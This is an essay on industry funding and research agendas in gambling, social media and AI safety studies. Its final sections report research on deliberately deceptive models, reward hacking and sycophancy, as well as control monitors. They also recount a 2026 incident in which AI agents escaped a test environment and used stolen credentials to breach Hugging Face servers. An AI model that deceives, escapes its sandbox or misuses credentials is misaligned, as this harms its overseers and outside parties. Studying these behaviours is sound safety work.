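Some academics won't take industry money or join any project that has it. Collins and colleagues consider this position morally indefensible because knowledge is lost as a result. They describe an expert who wrote an excellent chapter for a book on responsible gambling, then withdrew it after learning that industry money had supported the book at the start. In another case, a European treatment centre stopped inviting a clinician who had taught there for about 15 years. The clinician had written a report for the national lottery. The report concluded only that nobody had studied the lottery's question and that someone should.

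These losses are real, and the clinician's students did nothing to deserve theirs. But in both cases a broad rule about association with industry caused the damage. A narrower rule against taking company money for one's own research would not have affected the book or the teaching.

Collins and colleagues also report that some of them had never seen a company try to alter their work, but that one was told his educational organisation would lose its funding unless he changed his advice to a government committee. He adds that he may have escaped pressure at other times because he was never asked to do, or declined, projects likely to produce very unwelcome findings. One such finding, he says, would be that fast machines with large prizes are much less safe in many small venues than in a few large ones.

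This may be the best evidence of agenda bias in the dispute, and it comes from the side that defends industry funding. Comparing published papers could not have detected this bias. Collins and colleagues also accept that both industry and governments are unlikely to fund researchers known for strong advocacy, which comes close to describing industrial selection.

The practical argument for industry money is that companies have the data. Critics can reply that some important questions don't require company data. *A scoping review of routinely collected linked data* (Boering, Jones and colleagues, 2025) found 17 studies that linked public records, such as hospital, crime and death registers, sometimes with surveys. The studies cover 2.1 million people, though this total counts some Norwegian patients several times. A Swedish team used such registers to find a 15-fold higher risk of suicide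 among people with a diagnosis of gambling disorder. Registers can show that a patient died, but not which games the patient played or how fast they lost money, and most countries lack registers as good as the Nordic ones.

Refusing the money could also leave some questions without funding. *Treatment of harmful gambling* (Seel, Jones and colleagues, 2024) searched for British evaluations of treatment since 2000 and found eight, none of them an experiment. But the industry-funded trust had planned to spend most of its money on treatment, so voluntary funding evidently produced little research even on the subject it favoured. The University of Cambridge's *Industry funding potentially compromising gambling addiction research, say experts* (2022) reports that experts want a compulsory 1% levy on the industry, which a major research funder could distribute.

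### Governments have interests too

Collins and colleagues accuse their critics of a double standard for distrusting companies while trusting governments that also profit from gambling. One of Collins's group reports that government funders tried to steer his work more often than not. In the worst case he describes, the European Commission wanted evidence for a policy of increasing gambling to create jobs. He objected that gambling employs few people for the money it takes in, and that many Europeans would dislike the policy. The Commission told him not to mention this, and the project collapsed. This is one participant's account, but few people would have reason to invent such an embarrassing assignment.

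Canadian provinces have a built-in conflict of interest. Kim, Dobson and Hodgins (2016) explain that the provinces regulate gambling, profit from it and set aside some of the revenue for research and treatment. In Quebec, the government owns the gambling operator, Loto-Québec, whose board reports to the finance minister. McAuliffe and colleagues counted Loto-Québec as industry, but eight (25.8%) of the 31 articles they classed as government-funded had money from agencies that depend on gambling revenue.

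Such classifications affect any measurement of bias. Suppose 60% of studies with gambling money reach conclusions that suit the industry, compared with 40% of other studies. If a quarter of the studies in the comparison group also have gambling money, that group's figure rises to 45%, and the measured gap shrinks from 20 points to 15. McAuliffe and colleagues checked for this by moving the agencies into the industry group, and the mix of topics still did not differ between the groups. Boering and colleagues write that the industry funded none of their 17 studies, but their own table lists a grant from Svenska Spel, Sweden's state-owned operator.

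Government money can also push research in the opposite direction. Delfabbro, King and Blaszczynski (2020) argue that many public funders of gambling research exist to reduce harm, so researchers feel a need to show that their findings matter for policy. Within the same government, a finance ministry that relies on gambling taxes and a health department that wants to reduce addiction would welcome different results.

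Governments' conflicts of interest weaken the claim that public money is neutral, but they don't make company money safer. Collins and colleagues themselves say people generally accept that competitive public grants leave researchers independent. Researchers can also seek funding from a general research council, which has much less at stake than a company or a lottery ministry.

### "No evidence of harm"

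In September 2023 the British minister responsible for gambling told a parliamentary committee that there was little evidence that exposure to advertising alone causes gambling harm. The industry's main trade body often says there is none. In *'No evidence of harm' implies no evidence of safety*, a letter with 53 signatories, Newall, Allami and colleagues object that it would be just as true to say that nobody has shown the advertising to be safe.

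Newall and colleagues blame the missing evidence on the difficulty of the research. People see gambling advertisements throughout daily life, which a laboratory can't reproduce, and most researchers lack the operators' records they would need to follow gamblers over time. Researchers have still found links between advertising and gambling, including a link between betting offers and gambling behaviour in one online operator's data. Newall and colleagues conclude that a government shouldn't need proof of direct causation before acting, because nobody has asked the defenders of advertising for equally strong proof that it is safe.

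A study that finds no harm is reassuring only to the extent that it was likely to detect harm. Suppose someone thinks a product is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and a study of it has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the study had a 90% chance of detecting real harm and found none, the probability of harm falls from 50% to about 10%. If it had only a 20% chance, the probability falls only to 46%. The letter makes a good case that research on advertising is closer to the second situation. The letter does not show that advertising is harmful, and a government still has to weigh the damage from a needless restriction against the damage from waiting.

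By the same reasoning, a null result from 29 studies should barely change anyone's mind about funding bias, whichever side they started on. Critics of the industry can also misuse missing evidence. In *The Lancet* in 2019, van Schalkwyk and colleagues called gambling an addictive product with "no evidence of a safe level". Collins and colleagues replied that most gamblers have no gambling problem, and that the rate of gambling disorder has stayed fairly stable since the 1970s despite a huge expansion of gambling. Those facts are evidence that a great many people gamble without developing a disorder, though they don't establish a safe level.

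### Better tests for a funded field

To test for outcome bias, researchers would need to compare studies of the same question and record whether each result helps or hurts the funder's business. The people recording this should not know who paid for each study. The researchers should trace money to its origin, including money that passes through charities and public agencies, and state the smallest difference their sample could have detected.

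To test for agenda bias, researchers could first list questions from outside the field, drawn from regulators, affected customers and research in other countries. They would then count the studies of each question by funder, and include the questions that nobody has studied. To explain the gaps, they would need to know which applications funders rejected, which requests for data companies refused and which projects researchers declined. Funders and companies could easily publish much of this. Researchers would have to volunteer the rest, as one member of Collins's group did.

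Researchers can also test the effect of funding by comparing the topics studied before and after Britain replaced voluntary donations with a compulsory levy, alongside those in a country whose funding stayed the same. If established researchers move to new topics, the old funding probably kept them from studying those topics. If newcomers take up the new topics while established researchers carry on as before, selection is the more likely explanation. If the topics hardly change, the field's training or lack of data may matter more than who pays.

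## Social media research and the platforms

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* comes closer to a good count of topics by funder than anything produced in the gambling dispute. Joseph Bak-Coleman, Jevin West, Cailin O'Connor and Carl Bergstrom, who had described the mechanisms of influence a few months earlier, collected 295 articles by 1,210 authors from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They searched public records for the authors' ties to companies instead of relying on the authors' own declarations.

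### Declared and undeclared ties

The search covered Meta, X, Google and Microsoft, each of which owns at least one social media platform. An author had a tie to a company if they had taken its money, worked for it or published with its employees. The team found these ties in OpenAlex, an open index of research papers, and in the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships, and checked the funding and employment ties by hand. They called a tie disclosable if it fell within the period for which the journal's rules called for authors to declare ties, which was three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*. An article counted if at least one of its authors had such a tie.

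In 20% of the articles, a reader could have spotted a company tie from an author's employer, a competing-interests statement or the acknowledgements. The public records showed a disclosable tie in 49%. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie.

The mix of funding, collaboration and employment was similar in articles that disclosed their ties and articles that didn't. So although joint publications were the most common tie, and some authors may not think of a paper they wrote with a Microsoft employee as a competing interest, this probably isn't the main reason ties went undisclosed.

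Of the authors, 21% had any tie, and a tenth accounted for 79% of the years of funding and collaboration. Authors with three or more articles in the sample were likely to have a tie, and those with six or more almost always did. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but so would companies seeking out scientists who are already successful. Articles with ties also received about twice as much attention on average from other scientists, journalists and policymakers. The team could not determine how much of the extra attention came from exclusive data, company publicity or the researchers' own reputations.

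### Research on users and research on platforms

To compare topics, the team linked articles that cite the same earlier work. An algorithm divided this network into five clusters of 31 to 82 articles, which the team named misinformation sharing, platform dynamics, mental health, social network analysis and political behaviour. Since 49% of all the articles had ties, about 49% of each cluster should have them if topic made no difference, or 39 articles in a cluster of 80.

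Mental health, social network analysis and political behaviour roughly matched this expectation. Misinformation sharing had more ties than expected, and platform dynamics had few. Abstracts in the misinformation cluster tended to describe experiments on people sharing false news headlines, while those in the platform cluster used more terms about network structure and dynamics.

This resembles gambling research's focus on the gambler. In an experiment that shows everyone the same false headlines, researchers can learn who shares them and whether a warning helps, but not how many more people see a false story because a platform's algorithm ranks it highly. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or facilitated research on labels and other "nudges" that discourage users from sharing such stories. Labels change the product, but like pop-up messages on gambling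 machines, they rely on users to change their own behavior.

The misinformation cluster had nearly twice as many articles as the platform cluster but half as many citations per article, so their total citations were similar. The team suggests that company money may have increased the volume of research on a topic that other scientists found less interesting.

The correlation may have other explanations. For much of the 2010s, most social media companies let researchers download large amounts of data automatically. Someone could study how posts spread on Twitter without a company partner, and would now appear in the platform cluster without a tie, whatever topics the companies preferred. Research on how rumours travel through a network also doesn't necessarily examine a company's design choices. The team acknowledges that its data can't separate selection from persuasion. The result is the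 best available evidence of agenda bias in this field, but it shows a correlation across five broad topics.

### The 80% estimate

The team also examined the articles' editors. Among 80 academics who edited 167 of the articles, 34% had a tie to industry, and none of the articles disclosed an editor's tie. Of the 295 articles, 194 had at least one author or editor with a tie.

Peer reviewers are usually anonymous, but 82 had agreed to be named, and about 30% of these had recent ties. The team assumed that each of the remaining 101 articles had two reviewers and that anonymous reviewers had ties as often as named ones. The chance that at least one of two reviewers has a tie is then 1 − 0.7², or 51%. This adds about 51 articles, bringing the total to 83%. The team's own estimate is 79.9%, with a range of 74% to 85%.

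Reviewers who agree to be named may differ from those who don't. The calculation also assumes that articles by independent authors get reviewers with ties as often as other articles do, though an editor might look for independent reviewers.

A bigger problem is that the figure could be this high even if most researchers had no ties at all. Suppose one researcher in five has a tie, ties are spread at random, and an article involves four authors, an editor and two reviewers. The chance that at least one of these seven people has a tie is then 1 − 0.8⁷, or 79%. The study describes the other fifth of articles as those independent of "industry influence", which suggests that the rest were influenced, but a tie such as a reviewer's four-year-old grant shows only that influence was possible.

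The definition of a tie is also broad because it counts a Google grant even if the article is about Facebook. The team argues that authors should declare such a grant when they study a competitor, and that findings about social media may affect every platform. That is a good reason to disclose the grant but a weaker reason to expect bias, since Google has little to lose from criticism of Facebook. The seven journals are unusually prestigious, so ties may be less common elsewhere.

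Other errors undercount industry funding. The team read editors' CVs and found that public sources had captured only 14% of the years in which those editors received company funding. It used the same public sources to search for authors' funding, so it must have missed a lot there too. Outsiders can't easily check either kind of error, because the team withheld its data, saying it could not adequately anonymise the people in it. The article does declare its authors' own ties, including a $50,000 Meta grant from 2018 that named West, though he received none of the money.

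### The Meta 2020 election collaboration

Many researchers work with platforms because they could not do the research otherwise. The best-known example is the 2020 election collaboration, in which academics and Meta researchers planned 17 papers on Facebook and Instagram.

Meta did not choose most of the academics itself. The founders of Social Science One, an initiative that builds partnerships between companies and academics, recommended Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker to Meta, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Stroud and Tucker then selected 15 more researchers and recruited them through the same initiative. The pool was therefore made up of people already interested in working with platforms, though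 some were longtime critics of Meta.

Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from Meta for the project. Some had disclosed earlier grants from the company. Facebook (2020) promised that the team would register its plans and hypotheses in advance and publish in journals that anyone can read. It also promised to share anonymised data, which an outside archive agreed to host, according to FPF (2023), a privacy think tank. When the first papers appeared, Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) described the academics as having "full operational and intellectual independence".

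Meta invited Michael Wagner, a journalism professor, to be the project's independent rapporteur, and he watched more than 500 hours of meetings. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but thought the project should not be a model for others. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed him about what he meant by "independence by permission".

The academics controlled the research design, interpretation and wording of the papers, but Meta could refuse a design on privacy or legal grounds and would not let them invent new features to test. They could switch people to a chronological feed or pay them to leave Facebook, but they could not test a new kind of feed that might reduce polarisation. This restricted which questions they could study but did not change the results of the studies they ran.

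The academics also had no access to the raw data on individual users. They checked the code and watched Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen. One team wanted network data, which shows who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, because another team was already working with some. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

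Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the experiments first. They had told Wagner they expected the experiments to show the smallest effects, and many of the early headlines were favourable to Meta. But the academics had their own reasons to agree, because experiments were the quickest studies to analyse and the most likely to be published in a leading journal. A larger study of what people see on Facebook had to wait, although the assistant professor leading it needed a paper for tenure.

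Nick Clegg, then a Meta executive, used the first four papers to argue there was little evidence that the platforms' key features "alone" cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected, and Wagner agreed that the claim went beyond the papers. He added that nobody serious had blamed social media alone. The academics had full control over their papers but not over how Meta described them, though they persuaded Meta not to release Clegg's statement early.

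The experiments were also poorly suited to detecting some harms. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that polarisation may build up over years of use, so a few weeks away from a platform might not reverse it, especially when everyone around the participant still uses the platform. Wagner thought an election campaign was the hardest time to find a reduction in polarisation. A later preregistered experiment with real users also took place during an election campaign, and an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain said it directly challenges the collaboration's results.

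### Sixty-three changes during the experiment

In one of the experiments, Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and compared them with users who kept the usual algorithm. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed. This seemed to show that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues object that the experiment treated an altered algorithm as the usual one. During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its news feed, designed to reduce false claims of voter fraud around the election. Using another dataset from Meta, they estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% from election day until the following March.

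To see how much this could matter, suppose untrustworthy content made up 100 of every 1,000 posts in the chronological feed and, given the reported 41% reduction, 59 in the algorithmic one. If the changes had cut that number by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78, a reduction of only 22%. But the drop covers only 51 of the 91 days, so about 32% is a better guess. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and a surge of false stories after the vote may have hidden part of the drop. On these figures, the ordinary algorithm still showed less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but the difference was smaller than the paper reported.

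Preregistration could not have prevented the problem, because the academics had committed to their hypotheses and analyses but Meta had not committed to keeping its algorithm the same or publishing what it changed. Startup Daily reports that Meta told *Science* it had made the changes clear to the researchers at the time. But according to *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, a critique of the collaboration, none of the original papers explicitly mentioned them. Guess and colleagues had warned only that a different ranking system might produce different results.

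Meta also had internal evidence about such changes. Tech Policy Press reports that Meta dropped some that affected Facebook groups after an internal study found a steep trade-off between reducing harm and helping groups grow. An outside researcher studying whether a platform can adopt a safer design without losing too much growth would find that study more useful than another comparison with a chronological feed.

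### The collaborators' defence

Researchers who worked with Meta reject the idea that it controlled their findings. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) respond to critics who accused their project with Meta of letting industry control how it coded variables and of belonging to a long-term effort to absolve platforms of responsibility. They strongly disagree with both claims, but agree that companies should not have so much power over access to data. Lazer had raised a related concern in 2009, as lead author of a paper warning that a privileged few academics could end up publishing work from private data that nobody else could replicate.

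The critics reply that others can't easily replicate results that depend on a platform's own categories and its software for sorting posts into them. This criticism is more compatible with the defence than it seems, because academics can have the final say over an analysis and still depend on Meta's definition of a political post.

One of the critics, Isabelle Freiling, told the University of Utah that nobody would accept such conflicts of interest in research on drugs or tobacco. This is an exaggeration for drugs, since companies pay for many trials of their own products. Wagner, despite his criticism, thought that the academics could not have done this research without Meta. His evidence suggests that the collaboration produced real knowledge about questions Meta was willing to have studied, but it gives much less reason to trust the choice of questions.

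### A legal right to data

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is meant to give researchers a legal right to platform data, so that they no longer need the company's permission. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, explains that the law's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that reach about 10% of the EU's population each month. These companies must give researchers access to data, and they can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

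One part of the law covers public data, such as posts anyone can see. Another covers internal data, which could include records of the experiments platforms constantly run on their own features. For internal data, a national regulator vets the researchers and the project. Under the European Union's detailed rules, a company can suggest ways to provide the data, but the regulator doesn't have to follow them. Researchers must also show that they are independent of commercial interests. A tie to a platform therefore makes access harder to get, which reverses the usual incentive.

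Researchers have been able to apply for internal data since October 2025. The regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller that Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

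In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), a research team recounts applying for TikTok data on the first day, after two of its members had helped test the procedure in a pilot. Almost four months later, the Irish regulator told the team that its application failed on five of seven points, partly because it had not said enough about its independence from commercial interests. A strict check may be reasonable for sensitive data, but it will be a heavy burden for a small research group, and anyone studying several platforms must apply separately for each.

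Applicants also have to know what data to ask for. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but Weller described these as underdeveloped and highly superficial. The academics working with Meta had a similar difficulty when they asked for network data, even though they could talk to the people who ran the database.

The rules on public data have had more effect. The Commission fined X €120 million. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* explains that the decision also interprets researchers' right to public data. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

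In Britain, TikTok, X and Meta tried to resist requests from Ofcom, the communications regulator, for extensive data on how they moderate harmful content, and lost in the High Court in October 2026 (Hudson, 2026, *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom*). The ruling concerns what Ofcom can demand and gives academics no right to see the data.

The EU extended its strictest rules to ChatGPT in August 2026, classing it as a very large search engine because the law has no category for AI services. As a result, researchers can now apply for OpenAI's internal data about risks to the public, though it isn't obvious how far rules written for search engines cover people's conversations with a chatbot.

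## Safety research published by AI companies

OpenAI's staff can study the data that outside researchers now have to apply for. They can also test unreleased models, and they have far more computing power than a university. Much of what the public knows about the safety of the most capable models therefore comes from papers by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two teams have counted such papers by topic, one up to July 2024 and the other up to March 2025. Less detailed counts extend into 2026.

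### Eighty papers from three companies

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) searched the three companies' websites and a preprint archive for papers the companies had published since January 2022. They kept the 80 papers about developing AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. They sorted these into 11 topics by hand and used a language model to check their choices.

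| Topic | What researchers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgements of their answers | 31 (39%) |
| Interpretability | Work out how a model reaches its answers from its internal calculations | 19 (24%) |
| Robustness | Make models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 (13%) |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 (11%) |
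| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce attempts by a model to gain resources or influence | 3 (4%) |
| Honesty | Get models to report what they have learned accurately | 3 (4%) |
| Safety by design | Look for new kinds of AI that are safe by construction | 2 (3%) |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 (3%) |
| Model organisms | Deliberately build misaligned models in order to study them | 1 (1%) |
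| Multi-agent safety | Study risks from AI systems interacting with each other | 0 |
| Control | Limit the damage a model could do even if it is misaligned | 0 |

A misaligned model is one inclined to act in ways its developer doesn't want.

The count of zero papers on multi-agent safety is partly a result of how Delaney and colleagues searched. They looked for particular words in the titles of papers in the archive, and kept a paper only if a company's website linked to it or its first author worked at the company. Their search missed Melting Pot, DeepMind's set of tests of whether AI agents cooperate. DeepMind also has a team for game theory and multi-agent research. Delaney and colleagues left out research on reducing risks from systems already in use, so readers can't tell from their count whether companies neglect the harm their products do.

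### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

Delaney and colleagues also considered three incentives that could lead a company to choose one topic over another. A good reputation attracts customers and staff. Regulation can make research necessary, for example if a law requires companies to explain an AI system's decisions. And some safety research makes the product more useful.

All three favour research on human feedback. In its best-known form, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed this as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more helpful and less likely to insult users or give advice on committing crimes.

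AI companies have reasons to avoid research on model organisms, which are models deliberately built to have dangerous traits such as deception. Building a deceptive model may alarm the public and give regulators a reason to act. It may also weaken the company's position in court, because a company that knew its product might be unsafe is easier to find negligent. No single company has much reason to work on multi-agent safety, because if several companies' systems cause an accident together, nobody may know whom to blame. Companies also have little incentive to pursue safety by design, which would take years and is unlikely to improve current products.

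A company's interests can harm research even on a popular topic such as safety evaluations. Governments increasingly require these evaluations, which gives companies good reason to develop them but also a reason to make them easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore think governments and philanthropists should support evaluation research no matter how much of it companies do.

The analysis is less convincing on interpretability. Progress there impresses potential recruits more than customers and benefits products only indirectly. Companies might welcome the research because it would help them comply with future rules, or avoid it because it could bring those rules sooner. Delaney and colleagues suggest that the number of papers may simply reflect the history and values of Anthropic, which produced most of them. Incentives that could either encourage or discourage research can explain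 almost any number of papers after the fact, so the predictions that Delaney and colleagues made from them are a better test.

### Research before and after release

Pre-deployment research studies a model before its release, and post-deployment research studies its effects in real use. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared companies and universities on how much of each kind they publish. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities.

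Strauss and colleagues first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk", "bias" and "testing" to find the safety papers, which removed about half the papers. They then used an OpenAI model to select those about safety or reliability, leaving 1,178, and to sort each into one of eight categories. They also divided the credit for joint work, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company was credited with half a paper.

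Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, and most of it concerned models before release. Companies lost interest in research on ethics and bias, which came to be done mostly by academics. Company papers drew 78 citations on average, compared with 22 for academic papers, so the companies' choice of topics may well influence what other researchers study.

Strauss and colleagues then searched all the generative AI papers, not only those about safety, for words connected with eight high-risk uses and problems. They found such words in 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers (4%) and 217 of the 3,578 academic papers (6%). The last two columns of this table adjust their figures for the different totals.

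| Area | Academic papers | Company papers | Academic, per 1,000 | Company, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Effects on behaviour | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising, hiring and other commercial uses | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

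The overall gap between 4% and 6% hides larger differences in both directions. Companies published on medicine and misinformation at well under half the academic rate, but they published on accuracy, which includes false statements and coding errors, at twice the academic rate. This fits the usefulness incentive, since customers will pay for a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes. Without accuracy, the shares would be about 3% and 5%. The reason for the difference in medicine may simply be that several of the universities have medical schools and the companies don't. The two groups hardly differ on disclosure and effects on behaviour.

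The numbers are too rough to support much more than that. The behaviour category includes "reward hacking", in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing the task, and this need not involve a user. Only 18% of the finance papers counted as safety research, so many of the others may have used financial documents only as test material. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addictive or relationship-forming chatbots, but they would have missed a study of people who grow dependent on a chatbot if its abstract used other words. They give no accuracy rate for the automated sorting, and they name different OpenAI models in different parts of the paper as the one that did it.

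"Companies" here also means mostly Google, which accounts for 969 of the 1,527 papers. Anthropic and OpenAI together account for 126.

Researchers use different rules to decide which papers come from a company. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) marks a reference with an asterisk if an AI company published it or if more than half of its authors worked at one. Suppose an Anthropic researcher is first author of a paper with three academics. Delaney and colleagues would count it as one company paper, Strauss and colleagues would count it as a quarter of one, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues would add an asterisk only if Anthropic had published it.

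Safety and reliability made up 16% of company papers and 12% of academic ones. This is some evidence against the idea that companies avoid the subject, but unpublished research weakens it. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an attempt at a similar count, points out that the companies all leave most of their work on making language models more capable unpublished. If a company publishes 100 papers, 16 of them on safety, and withholds another 100 on capabilities, safety makes up 8% of its research.

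### Safety papers up to 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a newer count of papers that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment. The count runs through May 2026.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

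The three leading companies together published 22 papers on extreme risks in 2023 and 38 in 2025. They published 20 in the first five months of 2026, which suggests a somewhat faster pace. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which also train large models, published none.

These totals depend heavily on what the counters include. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists 21 outputs from Anthropic that year, 14 from Google DeepMind and 13 from OpenAI, compared with 20, 9 and 9 in the Index. Reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry in the *Shallow review*, and a researcher whose work it covers complained that one section contained invented titles. Paper counts also don't measure quality. The institute built its count from *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, where the compiler, Zach Stein-Perlman, warns that the value of a company's research mostly shows whether good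 researchers want to work for it.

Neither of these counts separates out research on released products. *Brainrot* (2026) looks at this more directly, using the safety priorities of seven model families and publication trends from 2022 to 2025. It concludes that companies and technical researchers overlook addiction and deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising. But it finds that discrimination and hate speech have been a main concern of developers from the start, so the fall in company papers on bias doesn't mean companies stopped working on it.

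### Explanations for the gap

Strauss and colleagues emphasise commercial incentives above other explanations. Detailed records of how people use a chatbot can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, and a company that publishes such findings gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. AI companies already face lawsuits over copyright and over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Research on an unreleased model carries less of this risk because the model has not yet harmed anyone.

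Companies may also concentrate on research where they have an advantage. They have the newest models and the computing power to train and test them, so it makes sense for them to lead on alignment and evaluations. But this doesn't explain why they publish little post-deployment research, because they also have records of millions of real conversations, which universities lack.

Only 6% of papers by university researchers mentioned any of the high-risk areas, even though these researchers have no chatbot to protect, which makes it harder to blame corporate incentives alone. Lack of access to data probably accounts for part of the low share. If so, the companies' control over their records limits research by both groups, and comparing the two will understate the effect of that control. Researchers outside companies also abandon topics for their own reasons. The non-profit Machine Intelligence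 Research Institute was a leading proponent of agent foundations, which tries to define ideas such as "agency" mathematically. Delaney and colleagues report that the institute moved away from the topic because it had become pessimistic about getting results in time.

Another possible cause is what the founders believed before their companies had products. Delaney and colleagues note that all three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The researchers left the companies' values out of their analysis because they could not tell which topics those values would favour. Strauss and colleagues trace research on alignment and evaluations to the view that the model itself is the source of danger. They think this view has drawn attention away from present harm, and say OpenAI has moved away from its early work on deployed systems.

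If the founders of AI companies worried about catastrophe before they had revenue, the revenue can't have caused that worry, although investors may have helped people with such views grow their companies. Bookmakers, by contrast, adopted the slogan "When the Fun Stops, Stop" in response to public unease about products they were already selling.

Both beliefs and commercial incentives would lead companies to do plenty of research on human feedback, so its popularity doesn't show which mattered more. Research on power-seeking and model organisms is more informative, because someone afraid of losing control of AI would want to study both, while a company has little commercial reason to. Together, these two topics accounted for only 4 of the 80 papers. This suggests that incentives mattered more than beliefs up to mid-2024, although models at that time were hardly capable of seeking power, so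 even a worried researcher might have studied something else.

Finally, companies may study harm to their users without publishing the results, and these counts would miss that research. Delaney and colleagues suspect that companies do more work on robustness than the papers suggest, because publishing a defence can help attackers get around it. That reason for secrecy hardly applies to a study of whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice.

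### Testing the predictions

Delaney and colleagues found few or no papers on model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, and thought companies would probably have little more incentive to study these topics in future. No later count of company papers uses the same categories, but there is enough evidence for a rough test of this prediction.

Delaney and colleagues were wrong about research on model organisms. They allowed that Anthropic, which pioneered this research, might continue it against its incentives, but they did not expect the other companies to follow. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers described training a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenging four teams to find it, and three succeeded. The Future of Life Institute now treats model organisms as one of the main kinds of company safety research, and finds that staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google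 DeepMind all mentor newcomers on the topic.

The prediction about multi-agent safety has held up better. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists 24 outputs on aligning multiple AI systems, but doesn't show how many came from companies. The institute doesn't include the topic in the mentoring subjects it lists for the three companies. DeepMind remains an exception, as Delaney and colleagues expected. In December 2025, its researchers published a proposal for keeping large groups of interacting agents safe.

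Safety by design also still looks neglected. Across the whole field, the review found 13 outputs on building systems that are safe by construction, compared with 44 on a single interpretability method. The British government had committed £59 million to one version of the idea, so the shortage of papers isn't simply due to everyone else leaving the subject to companies.

Delaney and colleagues also expected companies to do more work on control if outsiders showed it was promising. This seems to have happened. The review lists 22 outputs on control in 2025, and OpenAI now has an AI system that reads the full record of what its internal coding agents do and alerts the company to suspicious actions.

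The incentives predicted fairly well which topics companies would neglect, but companies did study the topic most likely to produce embarrassing results. Perhaps the researchers' own worries outweighed the companies' interests. The incentives may also have changed, because once real models started to deceive people or cheat on tests, studying those problems helped companies fix their products.

### Unwelcome findings

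The growth of research on model organisms is one reason to doubt a simple parallel between the AI and gambling industries. Responsible gambling campaigns attributed harm to a vulnerable minority of customers, whereas alignment researchers look for its cause in the product. AI companies have also published many findings that reflect badly on their own models.

In the only model organisms paper among the 80, Anthropic researchers and others trained models to be deceptive and found that they generally stayed deceptive after safety training. Anthropic researchers also studied human feedback, the technique that made chatbots commercially attractive. They found that people and the automated systems trained on their preferences sometimes choose a well-written answer that agrees with the user over a correct one. Anthropic also concedes in its safety policy that AI systems will do much of the research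 behind its risk assessments and could be capable of "deception, manipulation and obfuscation of evidence".

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in August. OpenAI would have found it hard to keep a break-in at another company secret, but it did not have to invite an outside investigation.

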